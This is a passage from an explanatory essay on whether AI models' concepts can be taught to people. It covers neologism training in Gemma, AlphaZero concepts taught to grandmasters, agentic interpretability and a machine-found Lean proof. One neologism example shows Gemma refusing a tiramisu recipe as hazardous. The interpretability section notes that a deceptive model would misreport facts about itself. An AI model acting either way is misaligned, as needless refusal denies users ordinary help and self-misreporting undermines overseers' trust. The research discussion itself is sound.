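People have no concept of what is halfway between love and a theorem. If a model represents each as a list of numbers of the same length, the midpoint exists simply because any two such lists have an average. Pierucci and colleagues agree that this isn't interesting unless the model uses the midpoint.

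### Counting the possible distinctions

Their mathematical argument is meant to show that there are more possible distinctions than descriptions, but it has the same gap between what is possible and what a model does.

A state is the list of all activations at one point in a network's calculation, and $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of all states that could occur there. A property is any subset of $\mathcal{Z}$, such as the set of states in which a feature for refusing requests is above a threshold. The set of all properties is the power set $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z})$.

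A description is a finite string of symbols in English, mathematics or computer code. People could in principle list every such string in order of length. Descriptions are therefore countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. Each description picks out at most one property, so the set $\mathcal{D}$ of properties that have a description is also countable.

The properties as a whole are not countable if there are infinitely many states. Pierucci and colleagues cite a theorem of Georg Cantor for this, and its proof is short. Let $P_1, P_2, P_3, \ldots$ be a list of all the properties in $\mathcal{D}$, and choose a different state $z^{(n)}$ for each of them. Now define

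$$Q = \{\, z^{(n)} : z^{(n)} \notin P_n \,\}.$$

$Q$ contains $z^{(1)}$ exactly when $P_1$ doesn't, so $Q$ isn't $P_1$. It differs from $P_2$ over $z^{(2)}$, and so on down the list. $Q$ is therefore a property without a description, and

$$\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z}) \setminus \mathcal{D} \neq \varnothing.$$

The definition of $Q$ describes it in a richer language than the one the list covers, because the definition refers to the meaning of every description on the list. The richer language would in turn leave other properties undescribed.

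Pierucci and colleagues then concede that real networks are finite. A computer stores each activation with limited precision, so $\mathcal{Z}$ has some finite number $N$ of states and there are $2^N$ properties. In principle, anyone could now describe any property by listing the states it contains, but the list may be hopelessly long.

For example, ten activations that can each be on or off have $N = 1{,}024$ states and $2^{1024}$ properties, a number with 309 digits. Listing which states have a given property takes 1,024 yes-or-no answers, one for each state. There are fewer than $2^{100}$ descriptions shorter than 100 yes-or-no answers, so fewer than one property in $2^{924}$ can have a description that short.

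Nearly all of these properties are random sets of states that follow no rule, so they are useless to a trained network. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most of the possible distinctions are arbitrary or noise, and that only experiments can show which ones a model uses. They also cite theorems showing that a network could compute almost any continuous function, whether or not people would understand it, but these theorems don't show which functions training produces.

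The argument is weaker still once we consider what a model can compute. Its weights are a finite list of numbers, so "the states in which this neuron's output exceeds 0.5" is a finite description of a distinction the model makes, even if nobody knows what the neuron is for. Anything that passes the first of the three tests also has a finite description, because researchers have to specify how to find it. Every xeno-representation that this programme could discover would therefore belong to $\mathcal{D}$, not to the region that Cantor's theorem proves to exist.

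A counting argument shows that almost every real number lacks a finite description, but every number that anyone has calculated with has one. Translation depends on whether people can grasp a distinction as well as point to it, and counting descriptions doesn't measure that. The length of descriptions is a more serious worry, since a distinction might depend on millions of weights and have a description that nobody can shorten.

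### New words for machine concepts

People can name something before they understand it. Hewitt and colleagues propose that researchers coin new words for machine concepts, as chess players did with "fork" and "pin". If players had to explain a fork every time they mentioned one, their discussions would make little progress.

A new word can also keep people from assuming that a model's concept matches a familiar human one. OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rather call its concept $\text{sentiment}_M$, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

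Their argument is more moderate than their title, which suggests that existing words are inadequate. They grant that existing language may be able to describe any concept, though the description would be long and cumbersome. Without the word "house", for example, people would struggle to talk about houseboats and courthouses. If this is right, the main trouble with unfamiliar concepts is that they are slow to explain and awkward to combine, not that they are alien.

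To try the idea, they added a word $w$ to the vocabulary of Gemma, an open-weight language model from Google. A language model stores each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. The researchers put $w$ into ordinary prompts $x$, such as a request for a recipe, and paired each prompt with a response $y_c$ that showed the intended concept and a response $y_r$ that didn't. They then adjusted only the new word's embedding $E_w$:

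$$\min_{E_w} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is smaller when the model prefers $y_c$. The rest of the model stayed fixed, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

Two of the three experiments taught the model a human concept. In one, Gemma never complied on the test questions when asked in plain English for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. It complied much more often when a new word replaced "ensure" in the request. In the other, the new word stood for variety. Without it, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7 when guessing a secret number from 1 to 9, so it had only about a 20% chance of being right at least once in 100 guesses. Random guessing has a 69% chance after ten. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses became much more varied and its chances rose sharply.

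Only the third experiment conveyed a concept from machine to human. Gemma scored its own responses out of five, and the researchers trained a word, $\text{good}_M$, on the difference between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When asked for "extremely $\text{good}_M$" responses, Gemma produced ones that it scored at 3.8 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not $\text{good}_M$" ones. When the request was for a tiramisu recipe, the $\text{good}_M$ response was effusive, while the other refused to give a recipe because cooking with hazardous ingredients might be harmful. People learned a little about the model's taste, but nothing they would need a new concept to understand.

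In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for a newer Gemma model. The words stood for seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and frequent use of the word "like". On average, using the words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. They then gave Gemma a questionnaire about what each word meant, had a stronger model condense the answers into an instruction, and tested that instruction in place of the word. The instructions closed 83% of the gap.

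The average obscures one failure. For frequent use of "like", the trained word closed the whole gap, but the instruction closed only 32% of it. This concept is easy to describe, yet Gemma's own description mostly failed to capture it. In the search for alien concepts, a poor description of something a model has learned, even by the model itself, is therefore weak evidence that the concept is hard for people to understand.

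The researchers also found what they call machine-only synonyms. They had trained a word to produce one-sentence answers, and when they asked Gemma for synonyms for it, Gemma gave "lack". When they then asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

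No English speaker would take "a lack answer" to mean a short one. Only the use of the word is strange, since the concept is ordinary brevity. But a word can affect a model in ways that human readers wouldn't expect, so anyone who relies on a model's English to translate its activations, as natural language autoencoders do, has reason to be cautious.

One new word in these experiments referred to responses to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference response. This was the closest the experiments came to an unfamiliar concept. People can define it, but they can't easily tell which responses fit it by reading them. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time when a request used the new word and 28% when the prompt gave five examples instead. Coining a word therefore makes a concept easier to refer to and control, but a user could ask for such responses, and usually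 get them, without understanding what they have in common.

### Whether different models arrive at the same concepts

One reason to expect models and people to share most of their concepts is that language models learn mainly from human writing. A model has to track many of the writers' distinctions to predict this text well, and even Pierucci and colleagues expect a large overlap as a result. But they point out that a model may also build intermediate steps of its own, which needn't match anything people write about.

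Models' concepts may also be translatable into human terms because all successful models have to deal with the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training data and goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's theory that an ideal reality underlies what people perceive. The paper argues that few representations are good enough for many tasks at once, and that larger networks are more likely to find them. If people's concepts also fit the world well, the concepts of better models might be easier to translate.

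To compare two models, Huh and colleagues gave both the same set of items and checked which ones each model treated as similar. If $\mathcal{N}_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ items nearest to item $i$ in model A, the agreement on that item is

$$s_i = \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^A(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

For example, if two models each pick ten neighbours for a photograph of a car and three are the same, the score is 0.3. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with each other. Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models agreed more with the vision models.

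Other researchers soon questioned how strong this agreement was. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison, using one model for pictures and one for captions. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours, as in the original study, the score was 0.135, so the models shared a little more than one neighbour in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. With 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008.

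In a small collection, the closest match to a picture of a car may be the only other car, so both models pick it. In a large one, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose, and the language model a caption about the same make. Agreement stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours with the size of the collection, and pairs of models of the same type still agreed in larger collections. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

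Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two statistical problems with comparisons of models' representations. Models with longer lists of activations look more alike on some measures even when they have nothing in common. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match tends to be higher by chance. To correct for both, they shuffled the items of one model and measured how much similarity remained. After this correction, the apparent convergence between models largely disappeared on measures of overall structure, but models still matched on which items were close neighbours.

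The dispute is still open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compares 204 pairs of models and reports agreement not only on close neighbours but also on the shortest network of links that joins all the items, though there is less agreement on exact distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that about 88% of the shared links in the pairs they studied join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little. But they also show that the way Gröger's correction handles the best-matching layers can remove a trend, and that part of Koepke's drop comes from looking at ever closer neighbours. They think the studies reach different conclusions largely because some tests are stricter than others.

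The level of detail matters more for translating a model's concepts into human terms than which side is right about convergence. People already have names for broad categories such as cars and animals. If a model knows something that nobody else does, that knowledge is more likely to be in the fine detail of its representations, where the evidence for convergence is weakest.

Pierucci and colleagues observe that two models could arrive at the same distinction without any person having a concept for it, so even if models do converge, that wouldn't show that their concepts can be put into human terms. Comparisons with people are more direct evidence. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) compares the dimensions that people and vision networks use to judge which objects are similar. Many of the networks' dimensions made sense to people.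 But people relied mostly on what the objects were, while the networks relied more on how they looked, and network dimensions that seemed to match human ones were usually less consistent.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the difference between models' concepts and human ones to grow. They note that models already react to tiny changes in their input that mean nothing to people, and they argue that superhuman systems must differ even more because people don't know how to do what those systems do. This conclusion doesn't follow, because a system can also be superhuman by working faster or by using familiar concepts more accurately.

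AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, so any concepts it shares with human players can't come from imitation. Earlier researchers found human-like concepts in its network, and Hewitt and colleagues mention king safety as one that turns up in chess engines. The earlier researchers were looking for concepts they already knew, so their results can't show how much of the network is unfamiliar. Schut and colleagues looked for unfamiliar concepts, and the ones they found often combined known chess ideas in ways that break with traditional principles. Pierucci and colleagues would class such combinations with mermaids and centaurs, which may be new to a person but are understandable to anyone who knows the parts.

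## Teaching people what a superhuman system knows

A new concept may be understandable to anyone who knows its parts, but somebody still has to learn it. The most direct test of this fourth premise is the AlphaZero study by Schut and colleagues, published as a preprint in 2023 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They extracted concepts from the program's network and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles.

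### From a preference between moves to a concept

Like KataGo, AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. From any position, the search rates one line of play best and others lower. Schut and colleagues reasoned that if the best line follows a plan, some pattern in the network's activations should be stronger throughout that line than in the lower-rated ones. A plan takes several moves to carry out, so they looked for patterns that hold over a sequence of positions.

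They ran the network on every position in a good line and in a worse one. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations in one layer after $t$ moves of the good line, and $z_t^-$ the activations after $t$ moves of the worse one. A concept is a list of numbers $v$ of the same length. To measure how much of the concept a position contains, one multiplies each entry of $v$ by the matching activation and adds up the results, which gives $v \cdot z$. The method then solves

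$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T,$$

where $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the entries and $T$ is the length of the line. Keeping this sum small pushes most entries to zero, which suits the paper's definition of a concept as something that leaves out irrelevant information. The problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on a merely good one.

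As printed, the condition allows a useless solution in which every entry of $v$ is zero. A working version has to exclude it, for instance by requiring the left side to exceed the right by at least 1. Suppose a layer had only two activations, and subtracting their values in the worse line from those in the good line gave 2 and 1 after one move, and 2 and −1 after two. The smallest $v$ that meets the stricter condition is $(0.5, 0)$. The second entry is zero because the second activation isn't consistently higher in the good line.

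A huge number of lists would fit a single pair of lines, since the layers that mattered most have 16,384 activations each. Schut and colleagues therefore compared the best line with several worse ones that branch off at different moves. This makes it less likely that $v$ reflects an accidental difference or a mixture of several concepts. They also reversed the inequality to find plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because its choice between them might be arbitrary.

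*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* used probes to find human chess concepts in the same network, and these probes require someone to name each concept in advance. The newer method doesn't require this, but it assumes that AlphaZero stores a concept as a direction in its activations, so it would miss anything the network stores in a more complicated way.

### Choosing what to teach

Most of the lists this procedure produces aren't worth a grandmaster's time, because some represent ideas that players already know and others apply only to the position they came from.

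Schut and colleagues began their search for advanced concepts with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two late versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. A concept that explains the stronger version's choice is probably one the program learned late in training.

They tested whether a concept could be taught by teaching it to another network. For each concept they collected prototypes, which are positions where the same $v$ separates AlphaZero's best line from a worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but chose the same best move as the final version in less than 20% of the test positions. They trained the student to imitate the final version's choices on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, since imitating a stronger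 player might help regardless of the concept.

Students that trained on prototypes improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The filter for novelty compares AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. The researchers ran the network on 17,184 positions and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and human games covered 7,857. The raw positions from AlphaZero's games covered slightly fewer directions than those from human games, so the difference doesn't come from the boards.

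They then measured how well each concept could be built from the main directions in each collection. If $u_i^h$ are the directions from human games and $u_i^a$ those from AlphaZero's, the novelty score using $k$ of them is

$$\min_\beta \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^h \Big\|^2 - \min_\gamma \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^a \Big\|^2.$$

Each term is the error left by the best possible reconstruction of the concept. A positive score means that the concept can be reconstructed more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test.

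Together the two filters let through fewer than 2% of the candidates. Much of the rest was presumably noise or familiar chess, so this figure doesn't mean that 98% of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be taught. But the selection limits what the study can show. If AlphaZero had a valuable concept that was very hard to convey, the filter would have discarded it before any human saw it.

The novelty filter is also an indirect measure of what grandmasters know. It identifies patterns that are less typical of the games they have played, but a player may know an idea for years without getting a chance to use it.

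### Four grandmasters

The human test had three phases. Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in puzzles that were prototypes of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and last phases at random, so neither set should have been systematically easier.

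Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept, and they saw no written explanations. Each phase had four puzzles per concept, so each player looked at 36 to 48 puzzles in total, counting the second viewing of the first set. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
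| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Everyone improved, though the fourth player hardly did.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, where it attacks little. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and the bishop retreats to e3. This detour prepares a queen sacrifice, although it seems to waste a move. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count means trading nine points for six. White stands better after the trade because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, but would be lost if the pawn were still on h7.

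Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move to d2 and later offers a pawn on b4, directly in front of White's king. The player who received these puzzles called the first queen move useful and the later pawn advance "not natural". Of four puzzles on this concept, the player solved none before the lesson and two after it.

Players also called the ideas "clever" and "something new", and one described a set of positions as "very complicated—not easy to understand what to do". These remarks are consistent with the concepts being new, but they don't show that the players had grasped them, since people often admire moves they couldn't have found.

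The researchers found it hard to say what the two puzzles have in common. They describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims, often by improving the placement of White's pieces, but warn that this description may be incomplete. To learn more, they drew a graph of how the concept relates to ones that already have names, and found, among other things, a link to White's advantage in space. So the player may have learned to apply an idea that nobody could yet fully put into words. The translation premise allows for this, because it requires only that people form the concept. But a concept taught only through examples is hard to discuss or criticise, and the next player has to learn it from examples too.

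### What the better scores mean

Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and say that four players is a small sample. The results for single concepts are also less certain than they appear in the paper. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error (a measure of how much the average could vary by chance) of 0.12. With that mix of rises and falls, the usual formula would give at least about 0.3. The gain would still be hard to put down to luck alone, but only just. If the lessons had done nothing, and each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about one time in eighteen.

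A more serious weakness is that the grandmasters had no control group. Some student networks trained on random positions for comparison, but all four grandmasters studied the selected puzzles. They might have improved because they had warmed up, or because they had noticed that the answer was usually a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility but argue that it is less likely with top players, who routinely look for unobvious moves.

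Their own network results give some reason for doubt. Student networks trained on one concept's prototypes also improved at random positions, and improved more than those trained on random positions. If the prototypes are good training material in general, a grandmaster could benefit from them without learning the concept.

A better design would teach each player some concepts and test them on both those and untaught ones. A general habit of looking for odd moves would help equally with both, so a larger gain on the taught concepts would be evidence that players had learned them. Researchers could also give one group a lesson with no useful content. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind with much easier chess puzzles, on forks and pins. Some learners got no explanation for the recommended moves, some got a placebo that sounded like an explanation,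 and some got advice they could act on.

In *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess blogger on the site Lichess doubts that the grandmasters lacked the concepts in the first place. The blogger observes that strong players often see an idea but reject it because they missed one critical move when calculating. Any grandmaster knows that provoking a pawn to h6 can weaken the king, but it is hard to see ahead to the queen sacrifice and judge that it works.

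This objection explains the low scores before the lesson better than it explains the rise, because looking through a dozen solved puzzles won't make a world champion calculate noticeably faster. But it does bear on what the players learned. The paper's own classification doesn't count strength that comes from computing power as superhuman knowledge. If AlphaZero's advantage in these positions is mostly that it searches further, the players may have learned only that a familiar idea deserves a longer look, which is useful but much less than a new concept.

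The history of Go provides looser evidence on a larger scale. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about AI, cites research by Shin and colleagues, who found that human Go players had improved since the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. It attributes the improvement to players breaking with traditional strategies, which didn't require anyone to extract a concept from AlphaGo's network. But players can copy an opening move that the programs often play without knowing its purpose, so the general improvement doesn't show whether they understand the moves or only copy them.

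The study is therefore decent evidence that some of the world's best players can learn something new from AlphaZero after seeing only a few examples. It doesn't establish how much of what they learned was the intended concept. It also doesn't show what an ordinary club player could learn, because the researchers deliberately chose people for whom the concepts might be just within reach.

### Michie's standard for a machine that teaches

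Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed in 1988 that people should judge learning machines partly by their ability to teach. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) sets out his three grades. A weak learner gets better at a task with more data but offers no explanation. A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols that a person can read. An ultra-strong learner's explanations make people measurably better at the task.

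Readable output alone doesn't meet the highest standard. A program could print a correct rule that nobody manages to use. To test for the difference, researchers compare two groups of people on new examples. One group, $H_1$, has studied examples unaided, and the other, $H_2$, has also had the machine's explanations. The effect of the explanations is

$$E = \tau_{\text{ex}}(H_2) - \tau_{\text{h}}(H_1),$$

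where each $\tau$ is a group's average performance. A machine can only be ultra-strong if $E$ is above zero by more than chance would explain. The AlphaZero study has no equivalent of $H_1$, so it can't show that AlphaZero meets this standard.

In earlier experiments, explanations generated by simpler systems taught people a winning strategy for a small board game and helped them rediscover merge sort, a standard method of putting a list in order. Those systems used inductive logic programming, in which a computer learns explicit logical rules from examples. Experts had to write templates by hand to turn the rules into English, and each new subject required new templates.

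Ai and colleagues tried to hand the writing over to language models. Their subject was fault-finding. An electrical circuit has exactly one broken gate, and the learner has to choose the most informative test. The best choice splits the remaining suspects as evenly as possible. If the smaller part contains a fraction $p$ of them, the test is expected to yield

$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. With eight suspects, a test that separates four from four yields 1 bit, while one that separates a single suspect from the other seven yields only 0.54.

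A logic-learning program learned this strategy from circuit examples. Several language models translated its rules into plain English, and another model condensed the results into an explanation. Three models then graded the explanations for qualities such as accuracy, depth and helpfulness, and rated the new ones above the hand-made templates that had worked for people in the earlier studies. The researchers checked the top quarter themselves before choosing which to use, and found that some with high marks did not account for the structure of the circuit.

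The analysis covered 144 people, of whom 40 learned on their own, 62 read the models' explanations and 42 read short explanations by human experts. Everyone then chose tests in new circuits and in two related problems, finding a blockage in a system of water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the problems, so the models' explanations did not measurably improve people's performance.

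The experts' explanations didn't help the group as a whole either. Among the 56 people who had started well, those given the experts' explanations did better on circuits than both of the other groups. But the researchers made several such comparisons after the main test had found nothing, so this result is only a lead for further study. They suggest that the experts' explanations may have worked better because they stated the rule briefly, while the models' were longer, though neatly arranged. Following an explanation can take more effort than solving the problem.

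The knowledge in this experiment was already familiar to humans. People have long found faults by halving the possibilities, and the program had written that strategy down as explicit rules. Access, recovery and translation were all complete, but the lesson still didn't work. The models dated from early 2025, and newer ones may well write better lessons. The more lasting problem is that the models used as judges gave high marks to explanations that taught people nothing extra.

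### Letting the model teach

A good tutor, unlike a written explanation, can notice what a pupil hasn't understood and try something else. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should explain themselves to people in this way. In agentic interpretability, the model takes the initiative in a long conversation, keeps track of what the user knows and adjusts its explanations, while the user forms a better picture of the model. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" methods, which examine the network's internals and don't need the model to take part.

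They apply it to chess. AlphaZero can't talk, but a language model with AlphaZero's skill could find out that a player understands sacrifices and struggles with slow positional play. It could then introduce a new concept under a made-up name, set puzzles just beyond the player's ability, and answer questions about them. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study couldn't ask questions. The idea of setting puzzles just beyond a player's ability comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best from tasks they can do with guidance but not yet alone.

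Kim and colleagues suggest two ways to measure whether a person has understood a concept. The direct way is to have the person predict how the model would classify a new input $x$, such as whether a chess position contains concept 23. The researchers then compare the person's guess, $\hat{c}$, with the model's classification, $c = f(x)$. When they can't obtain $f$, they can measure results instead, such as whether the player's Elo rating goes up.

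These two measures can give different results. Someone might recognise concept 23 on sight and still not know what to play, and a player's rating might rise for reasons unrelated to the lessons. Using both would be more informative than the scores in the AlphaZero study, which depended only on the move. The grandmasters also summarised their thinking in their own words, but those comments didn't count towards the scores. If a grandmaster could also sort new positions by concept, it would be much harder to argue that the lesson had taught only a preference for unusual moves.

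*Because we have LLMs* contains no experiment. It acknowledges that results are hard to repeat because every conversation goes differently. Tests on people are also expensive, so it suggests using language models as stand-ins for the pupils during development. Ai and colleagues' result is a reason for caution, because the marks their models gave were a poor guide to what people would learn, although those models were acting as judges, not as pupils.

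The model may also be unable to explain what it knows. Kim and colleagues compare models to native speakers, who produce correct sentences but can't explain the grammar. A language model's account of its own choices might be plausible but not match its computation. Kim and colleagues suggest that a person and a model could work out the reasons together, with the person posing hypothetical cases and the model describing how it would respond. They also propose combining conversation with inspection to find out what a particular part of the network does. Researchers would switch off or strengthen parts of the network while asking the model to explain what has changed, as surgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery.

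A deceptive model would be a bad teacher of facts about itself, and Kim and colleagues say that inspective methods may be a better fit for high-stakes safety work. Their proposal needs the system's cooperation, so it gives up part of the argument from computational transparency, which was strong because it didn't need that cooperation. The loss is small for chess, because a player can test a dishonest lesson at the board.

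### Perfect play with nothing to explain it

All these methods assume that the system has concepts to pass on. Another source of superhuman chess play apparently has no concepts.

An endgame database lists every possible position with a certain few pieces, together with its result under perfect play. A computer builds it backwards from checkmate. Let $d(x)$ be the number of moves by either side until the stronger side wins from position $x$, so that $d(x) = 0$ if $x$ is checkmate. For every other won position,

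$$d(x) = \begin{cases} 1 + \min_y d(y) & \text{if the stronger side is to move,} \\ 1 + \max_y d(y) & \text{if the weaker side is to move,} \end{cases}$$

where $y$ ranges over the positions that one move can lead to. The stronger side takes the quickest win and the weaker side holds out for as long as it can. In the first line, only moves to won positions count, and in the second, every move must lead to one. Positions that never receive a number aren't wins.

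Anyone can follow this procedure, and the finished table contains no errors. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) used such tables to count the mistakes that Leela Chess Zero, a program in the style of AlphaZero, made even in endings with only three or four pieces on the board.

One chess ending shows how little a perfect table may teach. In 1975, chess theorists considered king and two bishops against king and knight a draw. By 1991, when The Spectator ran a column about the ending called *Brace of bishops*, players knew that the bishops can win from all but a few freak positions. As a result, the official rules now gave players 75 moves to make progress in this ending before the game counted as a draw, instead of the usual 50.

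The columnist had won this ending in 1975, taking the knight after 25 moves, with "no idea what the correct strategy was". The columnist had tried to crowd the enemy king and knight into a corner. Sixteen years later, after the ending had been solved, the columnist was still asking for someone with a database to say how good those moves were.

So people learned from the databases that the bishops win, but they didn't learn a method for winning. A. J. Roycroft, a British expert on endings, worked on this problem with the computer scientist Don Beal. The title of their 1991 paper refers to making "dumb" endgame databases talk.

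This ending fully satisfies the premise about access. The program that filled in the table is short and easy to understand, but it contains only instructions for making the table, with no advice on how to win. A player would need a different algorithm, short enough to memorize, and there may not be one. The method that Schut and colleagues used on AlphaZero would not work here, because a table has no activations to compare. AlphaZero's network has far fewer numbers than chess has positions, so it has to handle many positions by the same rule, and a student might learn such rules. The table doesn't need them because it has an entry for each position.

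People have still drawn some advice from the tables. The English grandmaster John Nunn published three books on endings between 1992 and 1995, in which he used the tables to work out principles that players could apply. The tables gave him infallible answers, but he had to find the principles himself by experimenting, much as a scientist does with nature.

### Readable rules and accurate predictions in biology

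Scientists face the same choice between systems that produce rules and systems that produce only answers. Ross King, who built some of the first robots to do research on their own, describes both kinds in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026).

In King's early work, computers learned rules that scientists could read. In 1990, King and a colleague published rules that a computer had learned for predicting how parts of a protein fold from its amino acid sequence. Two years later, King's group used inductive logic programming to learn how the chemical structure of drugs related to the antibiotic trimethoprim affects how they bind to their target enzyme.

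People could read these rules because the researchers had supplied the vocabulary. The drug-design program combined chemical facts that people had written down. Such a rule can be new to science even though every term in it is familiar, so it hardly needs translating. But the program can't easily express anything that its vocabulary doesn't cover. King thinks no one has yet worked out how a machine could change its own language and invent concepts that its designers didn't specify.

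AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, belongs to the other kind. Its database contains predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. King notes that networks like this often predict accurately without the explicit theories that scientists have traditionally preferred. For someone who wants to know why a protein folds as it does, the database is somewhat like an endgame database, although people can also look inside AlphaFold's network.

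Researchers found a new class of biomarkers inside a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease, which suggests how examining a model's internals can be useful. A biomarker is much easier to teach than a chess concept. A grandmaster has to recognise the right moment for a strange move, under time pressure and in a position nobody has seen before. A doctor only needs to know what to measure and what the result implies, which takes an afternoon to learn, and other scientists can check the link in patients without using the model. Finding out why the biomarker is associated with the disease may take years of ordinary research, and the model can't shorten that work much if it has learned only the correlation.

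## Results that are checked but not understood

Doctors can rely on a biomarker for years before anyone finds out why it works. Mathematicians rarely face this problem, because the argument that establishes a theorem usually gives them some idea of why it is true. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released on 20 November 2026 is an exception. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. It consisted of about 17 million lines of the formal language Lean, with no readable exposition. Anyone could download it and look at every step, but McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

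The hypothesis is about prime numbers, which thin out along the number line at a predictable average rate. As Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, puts it, their actual distribution never strays too far from the expected pattern. The exact statement uses the zeta function,

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots,$$

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers $s$ where this sum has no finite value. Apart from some well-understood zeros at $-2, -4, -6$ and so on, every $s$ with $\zeta(s) = 0$ has real part exactly ½. Alpöge's proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that keep track of, for example, the primes ending in 7.

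### What the computers checked and what people had to read

The Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics) certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written programs had checked every step. Two of these programs have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that another checker, nanoda, checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

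No computer can confirm that the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians care about, so somebody has to read the statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through it clause by clause. The line about the zeta function was already in Mathlib and had been vetted by experts, but the lines about L-functions were new. Two of the new lines contain a strict inequality that excludes some zeros with real part 0, so writing "less than or equal to" instead of "less than" would have made the statement false.

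So people had to understand about twenty lines out of 17 million to be certain of the result.

### How long the proof is

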